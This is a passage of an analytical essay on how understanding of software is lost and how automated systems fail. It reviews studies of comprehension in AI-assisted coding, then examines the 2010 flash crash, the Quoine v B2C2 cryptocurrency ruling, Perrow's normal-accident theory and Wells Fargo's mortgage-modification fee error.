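| Cognitive | People | The team's ability to reason about a change | Nobody on the team knows that the bank forgets payment numbers |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | The match between the system and its purpose | Nothing records why the limit is 23 hours |

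*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. Some authors call it comprehension debt. The debt therefore depends on the work as well as the people. The shop's team could manage for years without knowing about the 24 hours, then have a large debt on the day the manager asked for longer retries.

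The three debts make one another worse. A newcomer cannot form an accurate mental model of a system whose purpose nobody has recorded. Developers without such a model make poor changes, and the messier code that results is harder to understand. Storey thinks intent debt is in one respect the worst of the three, because a team can tidy its code later but may be unable to recover the reason for a decision once the people who made it have left.

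Storey takes the idea of a shared theory from Naur but is more hopeful than he is about writing things down. She suggests, among other remedies, that teams keep short records of what they decided, why, and what they chose not to do. The compiler team Naur describes had excellent documents and still needed advice. Both views can be right if a team can write down the reasons for a decision but needs practice to learn how to use them.

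So far, most of the evidence that cognitive debt causes trouble in companies is testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and online discussions, whose writers blamed it for harder maintenance and debugging, scattered knowledge and lower productivity. The review shows that programmers recognise the description, but it does not measure the harm, and the researchers make no claim about how common these problems are. Many of the accounts they found were responses to an earlier post by Storey, who co-wrote the review.

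Some evidence suggests that AI tools could also reduce intent debt. To get useful work from an AI system, developers have to tell it things they used to keep in their heads. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described writing down their unspoken knowledge as context and standards for AI to follow. People who join the team later can read the same notes. But Microsoft sells such tools, and the developers' accounts do not prove that the notes are complete.

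### Code that nobody had to think through

Programmers have long used code they did not fully understand, from libraries or web forums. But someone who writes code, even badly, has to decide what it should do at each step, and so forms at least a partial mental model of it. Someone who accepts code from an AI system can skip those decisions.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that its coding agent had written more than 80% of the code merged into its own codebase as of May 2026, according to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A *coding agent* is an AI system that can read a whole codebase, edit files and run commands with limited human help. Anthropic sells the agent and calculated the figure itself, and few other companies are likely to use AI as heavily. The figure also does not show how closely Anthropic's staff read the code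 before accepting it.

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations, most of whom also use such agents themselves. One of the six main problems they identified was comprehension debt, which builds up because agents produce code faster than developers can understand and review it. An emerging response among these builders is to preserve the specifications, tests and surrounding infrastructure instead of the code, which an agent would rebuild whenever needed.

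This might work well against implementation errors, but it would do little about specification errors, which every rebuilt version would inherit. It would also require the specification to include everything important, and the shop's specification never included the reason for the 23-hour limit.

### Finding errors in one's own code and in AI-assisted code

Oertel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people understand code less well when AI helps them produce it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The study used three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant completed one task unaided and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers rotated the tasks between these conditions so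 that an easy task would not favour any of them. They did not mention that a comprehension test would follow, so that participants would not study their code unusually hard.

They then planted errors, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, for the participants to find. There were four in each of a participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

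| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last column come from a statistical model that allows for differences in experience, skill and task. Oertel and colleagues summarise the first two rows as people being 20% faster with self-written code and finding 11% more errors. Both figures are relative. In absolute terms, participants found about 3.5 of the four errors in their own code and 3.2 in the AI-assisted code. The difference in time per error was only just statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a saving of anything from 1% to 38%.

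The AI also cut the time participants took to produce a program from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. Each search for errors then took 30 seconds longer, so using the AI would still save time overall unless a program needed more than about twenty searches. The missed errors are a better reason for concern. Participants overlooked 20% of the errors in AI-assisted code and 11.5% in their own, and one missed error in a payment program can do far more harm than a ten-minute delay.

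People did not make up for their weaker understanding by checking more. The screen recordings showed about as much testing in both conditions, and ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

The researchers acknowledge that the test may have measured memory as much as understanding. Participants said that they had found 34% of the errors in AI-assisted code by remembering the original, compared with 59% in their own code. But remembering the original is a real advantage to a programmer when code changes, whether or not it counts as understanding.

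It is harder to say how far the result extends beyond the experiment. Each program was a single method, and some participants expected the difference to grow with larger programs. The AI was a fairly small model that ran on the researchers' own machines with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. A stronger model would have needed fewer corrections, so participants might have learned even less about the code. It might also have written code closer to what they expected, which would have been easier to follow. Participants also used a chat assistant, whereas many developers now use agents that edit the files themselves.

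### Learning with AI and working with an agent

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how well people learn a new tool. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for the Python language that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

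The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not. Shen and Tamkin did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the opposite result.

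They think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Five of Oertel's participants likewise said that getting the code wrong the first time had taught them where to look later.

The trial measured knowledge of a library, which is different from knowledge of one's own program. A programmer may know Trio well and still not know what a colleague's code is for. The trial also found no significant difference in speed and tested one library for about an hour, so it does not prove that AI makes people slower and dumber. Some commentators had taken it as proof, an interpretation Goedecke questioned in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

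In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two tools. One was an agent that edited their files directly. The other was a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the program themselves. Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions tailored to their own code, seeing only the parts the researchers showed them.

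Agent users made more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally count as large. The experiment compared two ways of using AI, so it cannot show what would have happened without it.

The students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better despite understanding their code less, because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. The researchers take this to mean that the agent supplies good code but leaves people less able to build on it. That is plausible, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of all students. The tool affected how good the first version was, so students who reached the same quality with different tools may have differed in other ways, such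 as skill.

In the experiment's chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming made better games. In the agent group, everyone made a good game, and prior knowledge affected only how well students answered the questions. This matters to any organisation that judges its staff by their output, because a manager who looked at the agent group's finished games could not have told who understood them.

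### Two studies without a clear difference

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, used a more realistic setting, an existing web application with 3,818 lines of code. Fifteen graduate students added one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the programmer's editor. With Copilot, they finished the first part in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

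With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they began the second feature. That should have raised their second score, but it did not. Copilot may have cancelled out the benefit of practice, or one session may have been too short for practice to help; the results fit either explanation. Still, a student can pass every test without much idea of how the application works. One passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but scored only 5 on the comprehension questions.

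According to Oertel and colleagues, an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 participants also found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. But the participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Oertel and colleagues mention both results, while Tavantzis and colleagues stress the second, so a reader who saw only one summary could get the wrong impression.

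Together, these five experiments suggest that AI assistance makes people understand the code somewhat less, at least for a short while, and that how much less depends heavily on the task. The AI users did not clearly understand more in any of the experiments.

How people used the AI seems to matter too. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four people who handed all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. In Qiao's study, students with higher comprehension went back to look at code they had just written nearly five times as often as the others. Oertel's participants were slower to find errors when they had copied the task description into the chat and kept most of the AI's lines. But nobody assigned these habits at random, so careful programmers may both check more and understand more. In that case, telling careless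 programmers to check would help less than one would expect from these differences.

Better evidence that attention matters comes from outside programming. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming, the harm almost vanished, even though they still had to use the aid. A developer who expects to repair the code may therefore learn more about it than the participants in the Oertel and Balepur studies, who were not told that they would be questioned.

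### The case against worrying

Many programmers respond that nobody has ever understood a large system as a whole, and Storey and Tavantzis and colleagues agree. Different people know different parts, and a team works well if its members know whom to ask. Gaps in one person's knowledge become a problem when nobody else can fill them. Knight's engineers needed only one person who could read the words "Power Peg disabled" and know what they meant, even if nobody understood all of the firm's software.

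This reply shows that partial understanding is normal, but not that any amount is enough. Storey argues that AI widens the gap faster and makes it harder to notice. Her claim about speed is reasonable where agents write most of the code, although she offers no measurements. Her claim about noticing is less secure. She cites research in which people who accepted AI answers uncritically became more confident even when the answers were wrong. But in Oertel's experiment, people who rated their understanding of a program lower took longer to find its errors, and Balepur's agent users reported that they understood less but preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy. Both groups seem to have noticed when they understood less. A whole team may still miss the gap, since each member may assume that somebody else understands the part they skipped.

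AI could affect how much understanding an organisation keeps when developers leave, because it changes what junior developers ask their senior colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe asking AI how to write something. The juniors still ask senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Naur thought people had to learn these things from one another, so the remaining conversations may be the valuable ones. But a junior developer who asks a small question often hears the history of the system along with the answer, and this happens less often when small questions go to AI.

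AI can explain code as well as write it, but people don't always use it that way. The best quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, averaging 86%, came from people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, but there were only two of them, so the figure means little by itself. Qiao's students, who were working against a time limit as most employees are, could also ask Copilot for explanations but mostly did not, and several of those who did found the explanations too narrow.

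An AI system can read the shop's rule and correctly report that it stops retries after 23 hours. But even a better model can explain why only if the reason is recorded somewhere it can look, such as a comment, a design record or the bank's documentation. Otherwise it has to guess, and a fluent wrong guess could do more harm than admitting that the reason is unknown. Storey similarly warns against letting AI write all the documentation, because a team can then have pages of explanation that none of its members has thought about.

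Still, AI explanations could make a dead program much easier to revive than Naur imagined in 1985, when nobody could ask questions about a 200,000-line program in plain language and get answers in seconds. If the reasons for most decisions survive in a company's old messages and records, a good model might recover many of them. The experiments provide little evidence about this because they used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are much weaker than those developers had by late 2026.

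The studies are also small and short. The five experiments had 15 to 54 participants, many of them students, who worked alone on small programs. Oertel, Shen, Qiao and Balepur tested people shortly after they finished coding. The gap could later widen as people add one half-understood piece to another, or shrink because, after a year, the writer of a program may remember little more of it than someone who had an AI write it.

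### Connecting lost understanding to harm

To show that lost comprehension harms anyone outside the team, a study must find that people who understand the code less introduce more faults, miss more of them or take longer to repair them, and that the faults reach customers. Lower quiz scores alone don't establish this. Oertel's experiment comes closest, since its participants missed more errors in AI-assisted code, but the researchers had planted those errors in programs that nobody would use.

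Counting failures that involve AI-written code would not settle the question. If AI writes 80% of a company's changes, about 80% of its faulty changes will be AI-written even when they are no riskier than the rest. An investigator would need to compare the failure rates of AI-written and other changes of similar difficulty. They would also have to separate the AI's own mistakes, which a well-informed colleague might also have missed, from mistakes that got through because nobody understood the surrounding system.

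A company could measure how well its engineers understand their code by regularly asking those responsible for a component what it does, why a certain rule exists and what removing that rule would do. It could then check whether components with poor answers fail more often or for longer. It would need to ask before a failure, because afterwards everyone's earlier understanding looks bad.

An experiment would give a firmer answer. A company could randomly select half of its changes and require a developer to explain each one to a colleague before it goes live, which is a stricter form of code review. Because failures are rare, the experiment would need many changes. If 2% of changes normally cause a failure and the explanations cut this to 1.5%, the company would need about 10,800 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Most university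 studies could not include that many changes, but a large software company could.

Measuring repair time would need a smaller trial. Researchers could randomly assign similar components to developers working with or without an agent, wait six months, plant a fault in a test copy of the running system, and time how long the team takes to find it. Some of the developers would have left the team by then, so the trial would also show how much of their understanding the team had kept.

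## How correctly working trading programs cause harm together

A team can understand every line of its own program and still be surprised by what happens when it runs alongside other firms' programs. Knight's router caused damage because Knight's own code was faulty. But programs on an exchange also react to each other's orders, so several firms can each run software that follows a sensible rule and together produce a result that none of them programmed.

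### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already more than 4% down on the day, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, recovered almost as quickly, and closed about 3% down. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published that September, is the main official account. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, wrote it with staff of the SEC.

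Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so sellers gain when it falls. The company owned shares and wanted protection against a further drop. TraderPlanet, a website for traders, named the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial.

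A seller of that size can give the order to an intermediary, enter orders by hand, or use an algorithm that takes account of price, time or volume. The company chose an algorithm based only on volume. Its target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a seller who follows this rule and keeps to a small share of the volume should not push the price down much. But volume includes resales, and one contract can change hands many times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and avoid building up large holdings. They soon resold the contracts they bought, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended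 up holding only about 200 more than before.

### How the selling fed itself

Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total. Whoever buys from it resells a fraction *r* of those contracts within the same minute, the next buyers resell the same fraction, and so on. Each contract the algorithm sells then produces, on average,

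1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

trades, which is the same sum as for the shop's repeated charges. If *V* is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

10,000 + 0.09 × *V* / (1 − *r*).

Starting from a minute with 10,000 trades, the loop runs like this:

| Minute | Sold by algorithm, 80% resold | Total volume, 80% resold | Sold by algorithm, 95% resold | Total volume, 95% resold |
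|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 2,520 | 60,400 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 5,436 | 118,720 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 10,685 | 223,696 |

If buyers resell 80% of what they buy, the algorithm's sales level off at about 1,640 contracts a minute, compared with about 990 if they resell none. If they resell 95%, the sales never level off. The threshold is 91%, where each contract sold adds enough volume to trigger the sale of one more.

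The sketch leaves out prices, so its volumes are larger than a real market could reach. Falling prices would attract new buyers or frighten the existing ones away long before trading reached those levels. But the sketch shows how the algorithm could react to its own effect as if it were demand. The number of investors who want to keep the contracts could be the same in every row.

On 6 May, the company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, or roughly 3,750 a minute. Within the previous year, it had made another sale at least as large, using manual orders and algorithms that, unlike the 6 May program, took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, or fewer than 250 a minute. A cap on contracts per minute would have broken the loop however much the other programs resold.

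For the company, this looks like a specification error. It presumably wanted to sell without driving the price down, but it wrote a rule about volume. The staff report does not establish what the company's traders expected the rule to do. It is harder to call the crash a specification error for the market as a whole, because nobody had written a specification for the market that the crash could violate.

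### When placeholder prices become real

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving so suddenly, which was a sensible precaution for each firm. Without their orders, some shares had almost nothing left except *stub quotes*. These are prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers entered to meet a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to accept them. Orders to trade at the best available price went through at those prices. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening under existing rules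 on obvious errors.

### How much the algorithm explains

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, quickly disputed the report. It said the company's orders were genuine hedging in a deteriorating market (quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions*, 2010). The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling.

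These small percentages do not rule out a runaway loop. A program that aims for 9% of the volume will stay near or below 9% however much harm it does. In the example, the algorithm accounts for about 8% of four minutes' trading when buyers resell 80%, and only 4.5% when they resell 95%, because the reselling increases the total volume. CME also had an interest in clearing its own market of blame.

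Still, the staff report's own figures give the response some support. By 2:45, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all investors selling to reduce their holdings had together sold more than 80,000. Prices also recovered while the algorithm was still running, so its selling cannot have been enough by itself to cause a crash. In 2015, American prosecutors accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but the plea does not establish how much of the fall they caused.

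The algorithm most likely added a great deal of selling to a market that was already short of buyers, and sold faster as conditions got worse. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the fall it caused.

A commentator quoted by Opalesque, a financial news service, said that "the algorithms operated as programmed", but that whoever started the algorithm should still be fully liable for the harm. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, asked whether brokers have a duty to enter and leave markets in an orderly way. Seven years later, a cryptocurrency exchange had a smaller accident that was similar in many ways, and the courts had to decide who would bear the loss.

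### From a changed password to 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a platform in Singapore where customers could trade cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what happened there in April 2017. Four judges ruled against Quoine on the main claim, and a fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented.

Quoine was also the main trader on its own platform. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place buy and sell orders. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the program made about 98% of the platform's market-making trades. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message because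 the setting for one was switched off.

For six days, customers used up existing orders, and the order book (the list of offers waiting for someone to accept them) gradually shrank.

This affected customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade. To check whether they could repay, the platform continually simulated the cost of buying back the ether at the current prices in the order book. Suppose a customer borrowed 100 ether when each was worth 0.04 bitcoin, so that buying them back should cost 4 bitcoin. If the only remaining offer is at 10 bitcoin each, the simulated cost is 1,000 bitcoin and the customer appears to have lost 996, even though the value of ether on other exchanges has not changed.

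When the platform calculated that a customer might be unable to repay, it automatically bought the ether back at the best available price, without contacting them. On the night of 19 April, it did this to two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, because a thin order book had made them look insolvent. The platform bought from that same order book, and for Pulsar it accepted the cheapest offers first and then more expensive ones.

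The last offers it reached came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform, ignoring very small ones. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the software, had foreseen that it would have no price to start from if the order book was empty. He therefore gave it a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold, after first choosing a much higher number and then 50. The deep price kept the program running and, if someone did trade at it, protected B2C2 against whatever strange conditions had caused the trade.

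The platform and B2C2's software made 13 trades at or just below 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 gave up roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at that rate, and received 3,092 bitcoin. The platform sold about 3,000 of those bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, a customer whose account held about 13.5. It could do this because Quoine had never built in a check that an account held what the platform was selling.

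At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

### Whose mistake, and whose knowledge

Quoine was not entitled to cancel the trades just because the price was absurd, since filled orders were irreversible under its agreement with users. A separate risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was not part of the agreement.

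Its main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract they entered because of a serious mistake. Singapore's common law requires that the mistake be about a term of the contract and that the other side actually knew of it. Equity, a more flexible set of rules, can also help when the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But here programs made the trades on both sides, and no human knew about the trades until they were complete.

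The majority looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he set the deep price. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so their behaviour came from choices people had made earlier. The court asked whether Boonen knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen thought such a trade unlikely and that his main aim was to protect B2C2. The majority agreed, saying that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

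It also held that the customers had made no mistake about the contract terms. They had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, or would stop if it didn't, but a wrong assumption about the circumstances does not cancel a contract at common law. For example, if a buyer wrongly thinks that a seller's oats are old, the sale stands unless the contract promised old oats.

Legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that nobody can expect a programmer to know about a mistake before it happens. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind. It added that the relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made. If B2C2 had learned on 18 April that the Quoter Program was down and left its own software running to profit, that knowledge would have counted against it.

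Mance thought this left out the most important evidence, the state of the market when the trades happened. A human trader who hears an offer at 250 times the usual price considers whether anything but an error could explain it. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded, and he would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades under the rules of equity. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He accepted that Quoine had been careless, but pointed out that a mouse chewing through a cable could have had the same effect.

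The majority thought the alarm in the e-mail suggested that Boonen had not planned for such a windfall, but Mance relied on the same e-mail as proof that B2C2 recognised an obvious error as soon as a human looked.

The dissent gives the more natural answer to whether B2C2 should have kept the money. The majority's test awkwardly puts a programmer who never considers when an extreme price might apply in a safer position than one who does. The court softened this by also counting what a programmer should have considered, but that made no difference in this case.

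The majority's argument about certainty is stronger. Both sides had agreed to let programs trade without a final human check, and other people may soon depend on the resulting trades. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance noted this, but neither side had argued that those sales should prevent a reversal.

### What the ruling means for an operator

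Under the ruling, a company that runs a platform is not entitled to undo trades because it misunderstood its own system. The Singapore Court of Appeal compared Quoine's fault to a falsehood told to its customers. If one person misleads another into accepting a third person's offer, the contract still holds if the third person knew nothing about it. Quoine breached its contract by cancelling the trades, even though nobody there had known that its price-quoting program had stopped.

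The appeal judges agreed with Quoine on one point, overturning a finding that it had held B2C2's bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, which had risen greatly in value, and had left damages for a later hearing.

An operator can protect itself by writing a right to cancel trades into the agreement, as the American exchanges had done before the flash crash. Such a right would have spared Quoine the lawsuit but would not have prevented the accident. The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for systems that could be said to have minds of their own. Cases involving programs that learn how to trade from data will test how far the majority's reasoning applies.

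### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably have recognised both events as what he called "normal" accidents. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, he argued that some technologies have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Systems are prone to these accidents when they have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that people did not plan and cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part soon affects the rest. Together, they let small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can react. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

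He was especially doubtful about adding more safety devices, since each one makes the system more complicated. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's description of the danger but reject his pessimism. They object that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also eliminate a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the links between its parts, or fit interlocks that block dangerous actions, and several of these measures make the system simpler.

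Engineers can prepare for accidents they have not predicted. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing everything that might sink the ship. Air traffic control similarly divides the sky into sectors, limits handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are safe largely because they are neither very complex nor tightly coupled, which supports Perrow's diagnosis. Other researchers had cited them as proof that good organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely. Dulac and colleagues also admit that loosening a system usually sacrifices some of the speed and efficiency for which designers choose tight coupling. How much risk to accept for those benefits is partly a moral and political decision.

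They also point out that Perrow focused on accidents that begin when a part fails. The flash crash did not begin that way, since the staff report describes no broken program at its centre. In the Quoine case, one program did fail, and several others, working as designed, then turned that failure into a loss.

### What the two cases show about Perrow and Leveson

The flash crash fits Perrow's description well. Traders who bought E-Minis and sold the matching shares linked the two markets, and programs passed on price changes faster than people could interpret them. The crash also supports his suspicion of safety devices. Firms that paused their programs were protecting themselves, but together the pauses removed the orders that would have kept share prices sensible. B2C2's deep price, which Boonen described in court as a circuit breaker, was also a precaution.

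The five-second pause in the E-Mini market supports Leveson's side. The exchange's safeguard reacted to falling prices without identifying the mutual fund company, the algorithm or the reselling. It stopped each trade from triggering the next for long enough that buyers could return. The timing of the recovery suggests, but does not prove, that the pause caused it. The pause did not prevent the collapse in individual shares, which traded elsewhere under other rules.

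Quoine does not fit Perrow's theory well. The final trades happened automatically and at night, but they came six days after the password change, which gave people plenty of time to notice that the platform's largest trader had stopped trading. The accident was also easier to analyse in advance than the flash crash, because one program made 98% of the market-making trades. An engineer looking for hazards would soon ask what happens if that program stops.

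Even without that question, a few constraints would have contained the damage, and none required anyone to foresee a forgotten password. If the platform had checked that an account held the bitcoin it was selling, Pulsar could still have lost its 13.5 bitcoin, but not 3,000. If the platform had also refused to buy ether at prices far from those on other exchanges, or suspended forced purchases when outside prices were missing, even that loss would have been unlikely.

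Perrow's defenders could fairly say that these remedies are easy to list after the event. They could add that Quoine had no access to B2C2's code and that B2C2 could not see what the Quoter Program was doing. Leveson's approach needs someone with the authority to impose constraints on the whole system. Quoine had that authority over its own platform, but on 6 May 2010 no single body had it over the whole market, because it was divided among several exchanges, two regulators and many trading firms.

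Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also difficult to test, because any accident seems to confirm it and a year without one does not refute it. Flash crashes have continued, including one in Nordic shares in 2022 that a mistaken Citigroup order caused. His theory is about whether accidents happen, but an operator also has to care about how large they become. In both cases, programs kept trading at prices that no human would have accepted, and a limit on price, quantity or speed could have stopped them before anyone worked out why they were doing so.

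## How a small error persists in automated lending

A wrong decision about a loan can go unnoticed for years, whereas the trading accidents came to light within hours because the money moved at once. Between 2010 and 2018, Wells Fargo used a program to assess whether struggling homeowners qualified for cheaper mortgages, and the program overstated a legal fee. As a result, the bank refused people who should have qualified, and many of them lost their homes.

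### From an invoice to a refusal

A *decision pipeline* is a chain of data sources, calculations and rules that ends in a decision about a person or a trade. A lender's pipeline typically has five steps:

1. The lender collects data, such as the applicant's income, the unpaid balance and any lawyers' invoices.
2. A program calculates further figures from the data, such as the monthly payment as a share of income.
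3. The program compares those figures with a threshold, or combines them into a score that predicts repayment.
4. The lender approves or refuses the application.
5. The applicant receives a notice of the decision.

Wells Fargo used its tool to decide whether to grant *loan modifications*, which change the terms of a mortgage so that the borrower can afford it. The bank usually adds the missed payments and certain fees to the balance, then lowers the interest rate and allows more time to repay. Under the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), which the US Treasury started in 2009, the target payment was 31% of the borrower's gross income. The bank also had to check that the new loan would probably earn it about as much as the old one. *How a Wells Fargo Counting Error Cost Hundreds Their Homes* (2018), an article in The Atlantic, describes both tests.

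Many of the applicants were already in foreclosure, the process by which a lender takes and sells the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender's attorneys charge for this work, and HAMP limited how much of their fees the bank could count. Borrowers who sued Wells Fargo alleged that the tool added this limit to the actual fee instead of using it as a cap, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022). In a sketch (the bank's code is not public), the difference is one line:

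```
fee = min(actual_fee, limit)    # the programme's rule
fee = actual_fee + limit        # the alleged error
```

If the allegation is right, this was an implementation error.

### An invented borrower just inside the limit

Suppose a borrower earns $2,400 a month before tax, so 31% of her income is $744. She owes $243,000 including missed payments, and the attorneys have charged $2,000, under the $2,500 limit. The best terms available are 2% interest over 40 years, which cost about $3.03 a month for every $1,000 borrowed. The borrower and figures are invented, and the example leaves out HAMP's other test.

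| | Correct fee | Inflated fee |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys' fees counted | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| New balance | $245,000 | $247,500 |
| Monthly payment | $741.92 | $749.49 |
| Share of income | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The extra $2,500 adds $7.57 to the monthly payment. A neighbour with the same debt and an income of $3,000 would qualify with either fee, and one who earned $2,000 would qualify with neither. The error changes the decision only when the correct payment is less than $7.57 below the limit.

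Once the wrong fee is in the balance, every later step can work correctly. The program calculates the right payment for a balance of $247,500, the rule rejects 31.2% as it should, and the notice accurately reports the refusal. A tester who tried various percentages in the rule would find nothing wrong.

The tool passed on only its yes or no decision, Wells Fargo spokesman Tom Goyda told The Atlantic, so staff elsewhere in the bank never saw the fee. Because other systems calculated the actual loan terms, the bank never charged customers the wrong amount. But this also removed a likely way of finding the error, since a customer billed an inflated fee might have complained.

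### How 625 cases became about 3,200

When Wells Fargo disclosed the error in August 2018, it said it had wrongly denied or failed to offer mortgage modifications to about 625 customers. It had foreclosed on about 400 of them, and it set aside $8 million for compensation, as HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications* reported. Three months later, Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report to investors, raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

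The first count covered a single calculation error, which the bank dated from April 2010 to October 2015. A wider review then found related errors in the maximum fees the tool allowed, which lasted from March 2010 until the end of April 2018. The bank said the new total was subject to final validation, and that total turned out to be far too low.

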